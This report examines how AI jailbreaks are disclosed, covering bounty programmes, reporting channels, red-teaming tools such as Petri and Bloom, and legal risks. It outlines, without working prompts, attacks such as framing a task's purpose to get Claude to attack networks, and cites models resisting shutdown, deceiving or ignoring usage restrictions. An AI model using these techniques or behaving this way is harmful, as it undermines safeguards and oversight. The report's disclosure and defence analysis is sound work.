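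Some finders make public how a company handled their report without publishing the technique. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, the maker of Grok, about a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of the model's answers, including redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave made the episode public in August 2026, they explained what he had reported and how xAI had responded, but not how the jailbreak worked.

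By then he had waited more than nine months, much longer than the usual embargo on a software flaw. Describing the company's silence publicly puts some pressure on it without giving strangers a way to get dangerous instructions. But the pressure is probably weaker, because a company can dispute or ignore a complaint more easily than a demonstration that anyone can repeat.

Finders can also publish a weakness that a developer knows about but has not fixed. The Star reports that researchers at the security company LayerX found in April 2026 that a few straightforward sentences about a task's purpose could get Claude to attack a computer network. They told Anthropic, but the weakness was still open weeks later, when the article described the trick. Fixing it might also have stopped companies from using Claude to test their own networks. LayerX's chief executive, Or Eshed, predicted that many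 attacks would eventually force AI companies to rethink this approach.

In a case like this, publishing the method is hardly different from publishing the prompt. Waiting for a fix might not have helped either, because the developer may have decided that the legitimate uses were worth the risk. A finder who disagrees can say so publicly, and customers can then judge for themselves, but the technique will probably keep working after publication.

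People can also have selfish reasons for silence. According to The Star, some hoard new jailbreaks to use them before the companies close the loophole. Others have signed a secrecy agreement in return for a possible reward. Anthropic's reward programme for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction forbids participants to disclose weaknesses without the company's consent, even after it has fixed them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a compromise in which researchers would keep the full prompts and the harmful answers secret, but could describe their work in general terms once the company had fixed the problem or an agreed period had passed.

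### The reasons researchers give

*On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) compares how researchers in a neighbouring field justify publication. These researchers build systems that let language models carry out cyberattacks, usually so that companies can test their own defences more cheaply. Such systems are elicitation techniques in the broad sense.

Happe and Cito began with survey articles and traced the field back to two early systems. They then used Google Scholar to find later papers that cited either one. This produced 16 papers describing 15 systems. Both researchers read all the papers and separately noted recurring themes. They then compared notes, agreed on a common list and went through every paper again.

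Thirteen of the 15 systems were published with some discussion of ethics, but only one paper mentioned an ethics board. Ten papers came with their code or other materials, and three more included example prompts. The most common argument for publishing, made in 60% of cases, was that defenders must prepare for attackers who use AI. In 20% of cases, researchers argued that their system was not yet good enough for real attacks. A few pointed out that similar tools already existed, that attackers were already using language models, or that defenders and decision-makers needed to know what was possible.

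The argument about defenders would be more convincing if the papers had given defenders more help. About nine papers relied on it, but only three in the whole sample suggested ways to detect such attacks or repair the weaknesses their systems found. Three others mentioned monitoring what the model does. A paper that contains a working attack and no advice on defence leaves most of the defensive work to its readers, although defenders can learn something from a demonstration alone, as they did from the attack by Zou and colleagues.

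Happe and Cito also noticed that some papers described the same system as powerful in one place and harmless in another. One team reported that its system fully succeeded in attacking five of ten test networks and at least partly succeeded in nine. In the ethics section, the team argued that the system could do only limited harm because it had few ways to attack. Researchers have an obvious incentive to write like this, because a paper benefits from impressive results but not from a frightening ethics section.

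Researchers have disagreed about whether to release code. Fang and colleagues withheld the detailed steps behind a system that attacks websites because they believed the potential downsides of release outweighed the benefits. Zhang and colleagues released theirs so other scientists could check the work and build on it. In the passages that Happe and Cito quote, neither team measures the harm or the benefit, so their different decisions may reflect different values as much as different facts.

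Happe and Cito favour openness. They think researchers should report a specific flaw in somebody's website or program privately, but can release a general tool, as the security industry has long done. For systems that act on their own, they would manage the extra risk by keeping a person in charge rather than by keeping the tool secret. Their sample is small and includes three of their own papers, all published with full code. Their percentages use 15 as the total, but the table of results has 16 entries. The study is good evidence of what researchers write about ethics, but Happe and Cito did not examine whether publication had the effects those researchers expected.

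### What conferences require

Conferences can make part of this decision for researchers. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs some of the main conferences on language technology. According to slides from an ACL (2025) tutorial, ACL venues have required coordinated disclosure with a fixed embargo since April 2025, and embargoes commonly last 30 to 90 days.

This resembles the practice of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software. As Happe and Cito explain, Project Zero gives a company 90 days to release a fix and then waits another 30 days before publishing the details. If attackers are already using the flaw, the company has only seven days. A similar exception would make sense for a jailbreak that criminals are already sharing.

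The ACL procedure specifies whom to tell and how long to wait, but not how much to publish. A paper could comply with it whether it printed a harmless poem about a cake or many prompts ready to copy. Waiting also achieves less when the developer does not reply, as apparently happened with most companies in the poetry case, or when the technique works on open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

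A conference may also review a paper after the technique is already public. Anthropic made its technique public in April 2024, and *Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Anil et al., 2024), the academic version, appeared at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, at the end of that year. Rejecting the paper could not have made the technique secret again. A rule can still influence researchers beforehand if they know they will have to show that they warned the developers. It has no such influence on someone like Pliny, who does not need a conference to reach an audience.

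## Are published tools for testing models also useful to attackers?

Besides individual jailbreaks, researchers publish tools that search for weaknesses, and datasets of the requests and attacks those tools use. A paper about a jailbreak loses much of its value to attackers once the developer has fixed the problem, but a search tool remains useful because anyone who has it can run it on the repaired model and may find a new weakness. The developer can also run it to see what the fix missed.

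How much the tool helps attackers therefore depends heavily on whether the developer uses it first. If the developer tests a model thoroughly with it before release, attackers can find only the flaws that the developer missed or decided not to fix.

### Models that test other models

Petri, a free tool from October 2025, uses one language model to probe another. A researcher writes a short description of a situation to test. A model called the auditor then plays the user, makes up any documents and software the situation needs, and holds a long conversation with the model being tested, called the target. If the target refuses, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try a different approach. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript for qualities such as deception. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), the post that announced the tool, describes an experiment that originally took more than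 an afternoon to build and about 15 minutes to recreate with Petri.

Anthropic released Petri because it wanted more people to audit models, which have too many possible behaviours to test by hand. The release included 111 starting instructions and the results for 14 models. According to The Rundown AI's *Petri at a glance*, the program has an MIT licence, which lets anyone use and alter the code.

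Bloom, which followed in December, measures one chosen behaviour in depth. The researcher describes the behaviour, and a series of models works out what would count as an example, invents scenarios that might provoke the behaviour, plays them out and scores them. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) released the tool with results for 16 models on four behaviours, including resisting shutdown and going along with a user's delusions.

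Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, develops investigator agents, which are models trained to prompt a target model into giving a chosen response. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) rewarded an investigator for prompts that worked, then penalised it for repeating strategies so that it would find new ones. On a subset of a standard collection of harmful requests, it succeeded every time against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, and 98% of the time against a larger one. It also got the small model to state falsehoods 85% of the time. Transluce also shared a demonstration of an agent that searched models including GPT-4o for whatever behaviour a user specified. The laboratory does this work because it believes that deploying AI responsibly depends on understanding it in detail.

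The announcement of Petri does not discuss misuse of the tool. The limitations it lists are about the quality of the tests, such as unrealistic scenarios and inconsistent judges, and Bloom's list is similar. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 starting instructions and invited outsiders to contribute more, including realistic misuse scenarios. Misuse was not a prominent concern, probably because most of the behaviours these tools look for are of no use to a criminal. A fraudster, for example, gains nothing from learning that a model flatters people or resists being switched off. But Petri also tests whether models cooperate with harmful requests, and one of its published instructions is for the auditor to get a practical murder plan from the target.

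### Why testers need strong methods

If a test fails to bring out a dangerous ability, the developer may conclude that the model lacks it. Davies reported that expert testers needed about five hours to get past safeguards against biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. A tester who gave up after an hour would have reported that the biological safeguards worked.

Gupta and colleagues deliberately gave models odd habits, such as growing increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and checked whether Bloom could tell these models from ordinary ones. It could for nine habits out of ten. The tenth was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did just as much. They then repeated part of the experiment with different models doing the probing. With GPT-5, the enthusiastic model scored only about one point higher than the ordinary one on a ten-point scale, while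 the gap was about six points with the other probing models. A tester who relied on GPT-5 could easily have missed the habit.

A model may also look safer than it is because it behaves better when it recognises a test. Anthropic rewrote Petri's instructions to make them more realistic and added a filter that rejects implausible messages from the auditor. On Claude models, these changes roughly halved how often the target showed signs of recognising the test. However, most models misbehaved about as often as before, and some missed opportunities to misbehave because the more realistic scenarios made them less obvious. The experiment did not show that recognising the test had hidden much misbehaviour.

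Testers also need tools that can produce new tests, because old ones become less informative. Anthropic points out that the questions in a fixed test can end up in the training data of later models, or models can improve so much that the test no longer measures anything interesting. Publishing only a list of questions would avoid giving attackers a search tool, but the list would become less useful to testers over time.

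### The better the method, the more it offers

A method that reliably brought out everything a model could do would be ideal for testers and for people who wanted help with a crime. Some improvements clearly help both groups. Earlier automated attacks often produced gibberish, which is easy to detect. The investigator model that Li and colleagues trained writes in ordinary language, so developers can see what sort of approach worked, but their filters probably have more trouble detecting its attacks.

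However, a tester wants to know how often a model misbehaves in many situations, while an attacker needs only one success, with a correct answer. Gupta and colleagues warn that Bloom is poorly suited to checking whether code works or a solution is correct. It could show that a model had agreed to help with an attack, but not whether the help was any good.

Petri also depended on its user for ideas. In 2025, Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios and strategies and worked best from specific instructions. Petri would therefore have been more useful to attackers who already had a promising idea, which they could test faster with the tool. This limit comes from the models doing the probing, so it will probably weaken as they improve, even if Petri itself doesn't change.

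The records a tool produces can be more dangerous than the scores. A transcript of a successful attempt contains wording that a reader can copy, while a score shows only that a model sometimes complies. *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) describes *MemoAttack*, an automated attack that stores what worked and reuses it. The paper recommends treating the attack's prompts, logs and stored memories as sensitive because they may contain reusable strategies. It gives overall success rates but leaves out the working prompts and the harmful answers.

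Published research on refusals has also helped people make open-weight models that no longer refuse. Davies found that even without such changes, open-weight models were 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones.

### A research prompt that became a jailbreak

A researcher can build an attack without meaning to. In August 2025, a researcher at MATS, a training programme in AI safety, was building monitors to detect when an AI agent was secretly misbehaving. To get realistic examples for training the monitors, the researcher built a system that prompted leading models to write them. In September, the researcher tested whether a criminal could repurpose one of the system's prompts. After two or three hours of small changes, the prompt reliably produced dangerous answers from one model. Within about three days, it had worked on three of the four leading models the researcher tried.

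The researcher later tested the jailbreak on 23 models from seven companies, using 179 forbidden requests about cyberattacks, explosives, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An automated judge scored each answer for how specific and convincing it was, and only a perfect score counted as a success. The jailbreak worked almost every time on all the DeepSeek models tested and never on Claude Sonnet 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. On Kimi K2.5, it succeeded 99% of the time when the model answered directly and 24% when the model reasoned first.

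These figures come from one run per model in each mode, and a convincing answer may be wrong. Some models also answered some requests without any jailbreak. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 15 of the 179, almost always presenting its answer as well-documented public knowledge. So a success on this test does not always mean that the jailbreak gave an attacker something new.

The researcher began warning companies in September 2025, but could warn only those that had a way to report the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. The public account, published in 2026, gives the success rates and names the general techniques, but leaves out the prompt and how its parts fit together. AI companies and government institutes can request a private report.

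One reason for publishing this much was that other people had already documented every technique in the prompt. Pliny also independently developed a similar jailbreak slightly later, which suggests that withholding the prompt will not stop other skilled people from finding something like it. But someone who had read all the earlier papers would still have had to find a combination of techniques that worked. When the researcher removed the six parts of the prompt one at a time, five of them mattered on at least one model.

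Withholding the prompt therefore seems right, and the published results were still useful to developers. The researcher was less sure about naming the models that did worst, because this puts pressure on their makers but also shows criminals which models to use. According to the account, anyone releasing a tool designed to produce misbehaviour should ask how many changes would turn it into a jailbreak. Refusing to build such tools would also have a drawback, since the UK AI Security Institute has used similar systems to test leading models before release.

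### Withholding the dangerous parts

Several recent papers answer the same checklist question about what safeguards accompany the release of risky data or models. *RedPhys* (2026), which presents a platform for attacking AI systems that act in the physical world, replied that the question did not apply because it collected attacks that were already public and released no new attack capabilities. This is reasonable for any single attack, but it leaves out the work that a platform saves its users. The MATS researcher's jailbreak and FAR.AI's tests both show that combining known techniques can make them more useful.

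*JailBound* (2026), a study of jailbreak testing, released its code and overall results but withheld the generated prompts, the attack records and the trained models. The code could still help someone with programming skills produce new prompts, though this would take more work without the trained models.

Maple and colleagues withheld more. They did not release the prompts, templates, code or exact list of attacks behind the MLCommons benchmark, and reserved the evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. They did this partly for security, and partly because developers who knew the attacks could train their models to resist them and score well without becoming much safer. Some secrecy therefore makes the scores more reliable when a test ranks products. But most readers have to trust those scores, even though the researchers found that automated judges tended to label safe answers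 as unsafe.

### Controlling who gets access

Other researchers release the material but set conditions. *AutoRed* (2025), which presents an automatic generator of hostile prompts, removes unsafe, highly sensitive or illegal content from its dataset and releases the rest to people who accept a responsible-use policy. The filtering probably prevents more misuse than the policy, since a criminal can agree to the terms. It may also make the dataset less useful for testing models on the most dangerous subjects.

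A little evidence suggests that such conditions are weak. *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, describes an experiment in which the research organisation RAND tried to stop AI agents from using biological software. RAND tried warnings, licence terms that forbade such use, checks for non-human users, and acknowledgements that an agent had to make before running the program. According to the newsletter, these measures did not really work against agents based on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude. This suggests that a written condition achieves little unless somebody enforces it, although the experiment does not show how people respond to a use policy.

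Vetting people individually is stricter, but somebody has to decide whom to trust, and a criminal may get hold of a vetted account, like those the forum seller claimed to have. Vetting also does not guarantee that approved people can do their job. After the UK AI Security Institute found its universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed this. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the institute could not properly check the final version. An independent researcher is likely to have even less influence over what a company lets outsiders test than a government body with exceptional expertise.

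Some researchers wait before releasing a tool. *There are Levels to It* (2025) trained models to attack other models through conversation but had not released the attacking models because of concern about misuse. Delaying release helps less with a tool that adapts to its target than with a fixed list of prompts, but it still gives developers time to prepare if the researchers let them use the tool in the meantime.

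A hosted tool would be a compromise. The owner would run it on their own servers and let outsiders submit tests, so the owner could see what people were looking for, refuse dangerous requests and close accounts. But outsiders would have to reveal their unpublished ideas to the owner, and they could not change the parts of the tool they distrusted.

When Anthropic compared several models as judges in Petri, GPT-5 seemed to rate OpenAI's models as better behaved than the other judges did. Researchers with a copy of Petri can replace the judge and see whether the result changes, which they couldn't do if they received only a score. Anthropic later handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people would see its results as neutral.

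Independent researchers who use a free testing tool can risk losing access to a company's model, because testing for dangerous behaviour means sending many requests that look like an attack. OpenAI warns organisations that build on its models that repeated policy violations can lead to the whole organisation losing access, and that it may block users whose activity in biology or chemistry looks suspicious. These rules make sense as a defence against criminals, but a university laboratory could presumably lose its access halfway through a study. An attacker can avoid this risk by running the same tool against an open-weight model at home, which requires no account.

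## How can a technique be reported to developers, and what do they do with reports?

Suppose a biology student discovers that wording requests a certain way makes chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI give dangerous advice about viruses. She wants the companies to fix the weakness and would like to write about it one day. Her chances of achieving either depend heavily on the company.

Companies have only recently begun to invite such reports. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses, have long been common for ordinary software. But according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), in August 2024 no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in its chatbots' answers. Anthropic was just starting to test an invitation-only programme for universal jailbreaks.

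### Where to send the report

Few AI companies tell outsiders what to do with a jailbreak. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the rules of 264 companies and found that only 18% mentioned AI risks. Companies accepted reports of jailbreaks in 27% of cases and of prompt injection in 71%. They accepted reports of model extraction, in which an outsider copies a model by sending it large numbers of questions, in 90%.

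One explanation is that model extraction, or copying a model, hurts the company that owns it, while a jailbreak mostly hurts other people. But extraction is also more like the theft that security teams already deal with. Piao and colleagues found that companies were most willing to accept reports about familiar security failures, such as leaked data.

The student's best options are OpenAI and Anthropic, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe as the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both pay for universal jailbreaks related to biological threats. OpenAI (2026) turned its bounty into a permanent private programme in July and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and must sign a non-disclosure agreement if accepted. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 on similar conditions.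 It also gives participants free access to its latest model for testing, so they need not worry that their experiments will look like an attack.

Earlier rounds of these bounties were easier to miss. OpenAI accepted applications for its GPT-5 challenge for only three weeks in 2025, so a researcher who found a technique that December would have had to wait for another round.

A universal biological jailbreak can earn more than a critical flaw in ChatGPT, which normally earns up to $30,000 before bonuses. In November 2026, Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reported new rates for security flaws in OpenAI's products. Rewards for jailbreaks can look small beside the top payout, but that is for exceptional discoveries.

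Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that a researcher outside these programmes has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak related to weapons of mass destruction, which is slightly too strong in Anthropic's case. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) links to a form on which anyone can submit a universal jailbreak for biological threats. The rules of its ordinary bug bounty exclude jailbreaks but give an email address for reporting them. Anthropic doesn't promise a reward or a decision by a particular date in either case.

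Anthropic opened another route for reports at the end of June, after a US government order had led it to withdraw Fable 5. The programme covers jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks, and it does not pay for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who are generally critical of the companies, praise it. Anyone can submit a report without signing a secrecy agreement. Finders can warn other companies, and they can publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic.

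Google, Meta and xAI (now called SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, which concentrate on problems such as stolen company data and access to other users' accounts. Google thinks jailbreaks need long-term work rather than a disclosure programme, and relies on the feedback tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried two of these tools. One let them mark an answer as unsafe, but they got no acknowledgement. The other was a form for reporting unlawful content, and Google does not guarantee that it will act on submissions. Neither let them explain the method behind an answer, which is what Google's engineers would most need to know.

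| Route | Who can use it | Secrecy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts | Agreement required | $50,000 |
| Anthropic's biology bounty | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts | Agreement required, and it still applies after a fix | Up to $35,000 |
| Anthropic's form for universal biological jailbreaks | Anyone | No agreement mentioned | None mentioned |
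| Anthropic's cyber programme for Fable 5 | Anyone | No agreement, but the finder coordinates the date of publication | None |
| Google's feedback tools | Users of its products | No agreement mentioned | None mentioned |
| xAI's safety email address | Anyone | No agreement mentioned | None mentioned |
| Meta's disclosure programme | Nobody, for jailbreaks | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Google is much more open about ordinary security flaws. It announced in *Expanding Transparency* that it would automatically publish reports submitted after 1 December 2026 that earned $10,000 or more. It will wait at least 30 days after the fix, and finders can suggest edits or remain anonymous. Google also reported there that it now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and that the average report is three times as long, because people use AI to find flaws and write them up. A jailbreak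 channel open to everyone would probably attract many repeated or worthless reports too, and somebody would have to read them. That is a reason to employ more readers or ask for better evidence, rather than to keep such a channel closed. Anthropic already rejects ordinary bug reports that come without a working demonstration.

### What the finder must keep secret

If the student joins Anthropic's biology bounty, she may tell people that the programme exists and that she is in it. She needs permission to reveal the jailbreaks, the test questions, the models she tested, anything about the safeguards, or who else takes part. Anthropic may store, use and publish whatever she submits, indefinitely.

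OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* had similar terms when it opened in April 2026, with a secrecy agreement that covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper could make xAI's silence public because he had not signed anything. A participant whom OpenAI ignored in the same way could not publish the correspondence, because the agreement covered communications.

The student's technique works on four companies' models, but according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it is unclear whether someone who has reported a jailbreak to one company under one of these agreements may report it to another. She could avoid this problem by warning the other companies before she signs, if they have a way to receive reports.

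Developers argue for confidentiality partly because an unfixed jailbreak is easy to use. A reader may need only an account and the text of the prompt, and can start within minutes of publication. In a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic also gives the lowest discoverability score to a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential.

Some details may be worth keeping secret even after a fix. Instructions for a biological weapon remain useful after the chatbot stops giving them. The experiment by Peng and colleagues suggests that attackers can sometimes modify a blocked jailbreak until it works again. Publishing the test questions would also show people exactly what the safeguards were built to stop.

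None of this justifies preventing a finder from saying, after a fix, that a company's safeguards failed and took five months to repair. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a compromise that would let finders describe their work in general terms and inform governments and other affected companies. This seems better than permanent silence, because it protects the dangerous details and lets the public judge how the company behaved.

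When Anthropic finds a flaw in another organisation's software, it aims to publish the details after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or after a patch comes out, unless there is a compelling security reason to do otherwise. Its biology bounty has no such deadline. The difference is partly reasonable because programmers can usually remove a software flaw completely, but that would justify a longer deadline for the bounty rather than none.

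Secrecy also puts some people off. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that comments about OpenAI's bounty on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, were largely critical. One person wrote that the work was well within their interests but that signing a secrecy agreement was a lot to ask. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, questions why anyone would sign one when they may not be paid. We can't tell from a few comments how many skilled people stay away, but those who do may publish their techniques on social media instead, which the agreements are meant to prevent.

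### Who grades it

The company that made the model decides how serious the jailbreak is. In OpenAI's test for GPT-5.5, a single prompt had to get answers to all five biological questions, starting from a new conversation and without triggering moderation. OpenAI could make smaller awards for partial successes at its discretion. Anthropic scores answers for detail and accuracy using an internal marking scheme, and participants must accept its judgement.

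Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that companies like to boast about how well their models withstand outside testing, so they have a motive to play down a successful attack. Even FAR.AI, which Gleave runs and which tests models for several leading developers before release, faces this problem. He and Barton-Cooper say that the companies listen to its findings but dispute their severity, choose their own timetable for improving the safeguards and do not guarantee that they will act.

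Finders have the opposite incentive, because a jailbreak that counts as severe earns them more money and attention. A developer may be right to mark down an answer that sounds frightening but contains mistakes, and in biology few finders could spot those mistakes. Outsiders cannot find out which side is usually right, because the confidentiality agreements cover both the submissions and the correspondence about them.

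Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want each company to publish its marking scheme in enough detail for a specialist to apply it, and to let finders appeal to an independent expert. If the company overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision, and the case would appear in published statistics. The appeal seems more valuable than the published scheme. An attacker might learn from a detailed public scheme for biology which pieces of information matter most, whereas an expert can apply a confidential one.

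### Whether anyone fixes it

The best-documented response to a reported jailbreak is Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to bypass the model's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes training a new safety classifier to recognise this behaviour. Anthropic suspended the model on 12 June and restored it on 1 July, when the new classifier was blocking the technique more than 99% of the time.

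The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers them instead. The 99% figure comes from Anthropic and applies only to the technique in Amazon's report. The US testing centre CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and, according to the company, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

Most reports will get less attention, because most do not take a company's newest model off the market. Anthropic has since promised to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, to start work on the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed them, and to notify the government of significant ones. These promises would be easier to assess if the company published how many reports it received and how long each repair took. For now, outsiders hear about the extremes, such as OpenAI's repair of two flaws within a business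 day and the nine months that xAI left Barton-Cooper waiting.

Some finders set their own rules for when to give a developer advance notice. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* reserves advance notice mainly for weaknesses that meet three conditions: people widely agree that the behaviour is undesirable, the weakness could meaningfully help malicious users in the near term, and a specific technical fix is feasible. Transluce treats most other faults, such as behaviour that makes a model unreliable or harms its users' wellbeing, as a separate category. This makes sense because keeping such faults quiet would mainly protect the developer's reputation. AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluators, requires them to publish a disclosure policy of this kind.

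Transluce counts universal jailbreaks among the weaknesses that deserve advance notice. But they don't fit its third condition well, because if Google is right that jailbreaks need years of work, there may be no specific fix. Transluce presumably means the narrower fixes that companies do make, such as training a classifier to block one kind of attack.

### Sending one report to several companies

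A student whose technique works on four companies' models has to find four sets of rules and fill in several different forms. In *FLARE-AI*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem and built a shared form. They compared 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, security organisations and public databases of AI failures. Between June and August 2025, they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

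Of the 12 systems, only three let people report anonymously, eight coordinated with other organisations, and nine allowed public disclosure. That last figure is consistent with what Barton-Cooper and Gleave say about secrecy, because the comparison covered OpenAI's general bug bounty and its form for reporting content, not its confidential biology programme. The forms had between seven and 53 fields. Many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, and even fewer had heard of the organisations that coordinate repairs to ordinary software.

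The shared form, also called FLARE-AI, starts with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. The answers determine which questions come next, so the student would not have to describe an accident that never happened. Only six fields are required, but she can fill in up to 30 to give the engineers more information.

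When she names the affected models, the program suggests who should receive the report, including the developers, security agencies and databases. It puts her answers into a standard format that the recipients' computers can read. She can download the report and send it herself, or have the program send it to recipients she chooses from the list, either by email or directly to their systems. By default, FLARE-AI does not keep a copy, which is sensible because a store of unfixed weaknesses would be an obvious target for thieves.

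The form saves the finder work, but it cannot make a company read reports or change its position on jailbreaks. In early trials, security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had already found, and Longpre and colleagues fixed the problems the trials revealed. They have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. They consulted mainly North American and European organisations, and none of the AI developers on their list was Chinese. This is a significant gap because DeepSeek's models are among the easiest to jailbreak.

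Companies can also pass reports to each other under the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement. Anthropic and Google are both members, so if the student told only Anthropic, Google might still hear of the technique, although she would have no way of knowing. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, but confidential sharing would not leave much evidence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for figures on how much the members use the agreement, which would settle the question without revealing any jailbreaks.

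### A proposed clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to take over most of the process. It would accept reports all year, check who the finders were and grade each jailbreak on a common scale, with help from outside specialists. It would then tell every affected company and the relevant governments at the same time, set a limited embargo and help the companies exchange fixes. When the embargo ended, it would help the finder publish and pay a reward funded by the companies. It would also publish figures on how many jailbreaks people had found in each model, how severe they were and how long repairs took.

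They model the proposed clearing house on CERT/CC, which does the same job for ordinary software. They consider FLARE-AI an early step because it can send reports into CERT/CC's existing process. Besides delivering reports, the clearing house would also judge them and follow them up, so a company could not simply ignore an emailed report.

Both work in the field they want funded. Barton-Cooper finds jailbreaks and manages research at MATS, and Gleave's organisation tests models for OpenAI and for government clients such as the EU AI Office. People like them could benefit from an organisation that paid finders and hired outside specialists. They disclose these affiliations and note that others, including CNAS and the Frontier Model Forum, have made overlapping proposals. The Forum is an industry body, so its support suggests that the idea appeals to more than the people who would earn money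 from it.

The plan also leaves some problems unresolved. The clearing house would need to hold working jailbreaks, and perhaps the harmful answers too, so a single break-in could expose weaknesses in every company's models. If it checks every finder's identity, it will lose those who will only report anonymously. A common embargo is awkward when companies work at different speeds. Suppose OpenAI fixes the student's jailbreak in a week and xAI does nothing. Publishing on the agreed date would expose xAI's users to attack, but waiting would let the slowest company decide when everyone else could speak. Ordinary software has the same problem, and CERT/CC's long record shows that it can be managed. But it will probably be worse for jailbreaks, because companies disagree about whether a complete fix is possible.

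The proposal also depends on the companies joining voluntarily. Those that already accept reports have the least reason to object, while those that now exclude jailbreaks would have to reverse their policy. But a clearing house that reached only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still save finders a lot of trouble.

### Legal risks for the finder

A student testing a model may break a company's rules before she has anything to report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that trying to get harmful answers from a model violates developers' usage policies. The most likely consequence is probably a closed account. A lawsuit is less likely, but it would be hard for a student to bear.

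Computer-misuse laws generally punish people for entering computer systems without permission. Typing an unusual request into a chatbot from one's own account is very different from breaking into a server, though a researcher who opened a new account after a ban would have a weaker defense. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main US computer-misuse law. The policy covers security flaws, but it is unclear whether a chatbot's dangerous answer counts as one.

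Copyright law can also matter. US law forbids breaking digital locks that protect copyrighted works, including software. The US Copyright Office has exempted some security research from this rule and widened the exemption in 2021. It is uncertain whether a model's safeguards would count as a digital lock.

A safe harbour is a promise or rule that protects good-faith researchers from legal action or loss of access. In 2024, Longpre and others called for one covering AI research, and in 2026 Longpre and colleagues still described such protection as essential. Anthropic's bug bounty rules of May 2026 contain a limited version. The company promises not to take legal action over research that follows the rules. Researchers must test only to report what they find, go no further than they need to prove the flaw, and obey the law. Anthropic alone decides whether someone has acted in good faith.

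This may not help the student much. The same rules place jailbreaks outside the bounty, so it is unclear whether the promise covers them. The promise also concerns only legal action, so Anthropic could presumably still close her account, and it does not bind prosecutors or other companies. HackerOne, which hosts the bounty, marked Anthropic's previous disclosure programme as protected by its "gold standard" safe harbour. That entry is blank for the current bounty, as is the entry for a separate AI safe harbour. The blanks may be an oversight, but a cautious researcher would not assume that either safe harbour applies.

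Joining a confidential bounty is safer because the company has invited the testing. In biology, then, researchers get the clearest permission to look for jailbreaks only if they agree to keep them confidential. Someone who refuses to sign a confidentiality agreement can still report a jailbreak through Anthropic's public form, but has less assurance that the testing behind the report was permitted.

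Companies cannot give finders permission to handle some kinds of evidence. If an image generator produces sexual images of children, the finder may commit a crime just by keeping or submitting them as proof, even though they are synthetic. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems warned people about this. FLARE-AI has finders state at the start whether their report involves such material. If it does, the system directs them to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the report.

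## How have governments handled the disclosure of such techniques?

Someone who discovers a technique can also report it to a government. Some governments look for jailbreaks themselves, and unlike a company's security team, a government can force a model off the market. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 off the market three days after its release because of an unpublished report.

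### From a phone call to an export ban

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations, which used it to find and repair flaws in their software. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and was available to anyone. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

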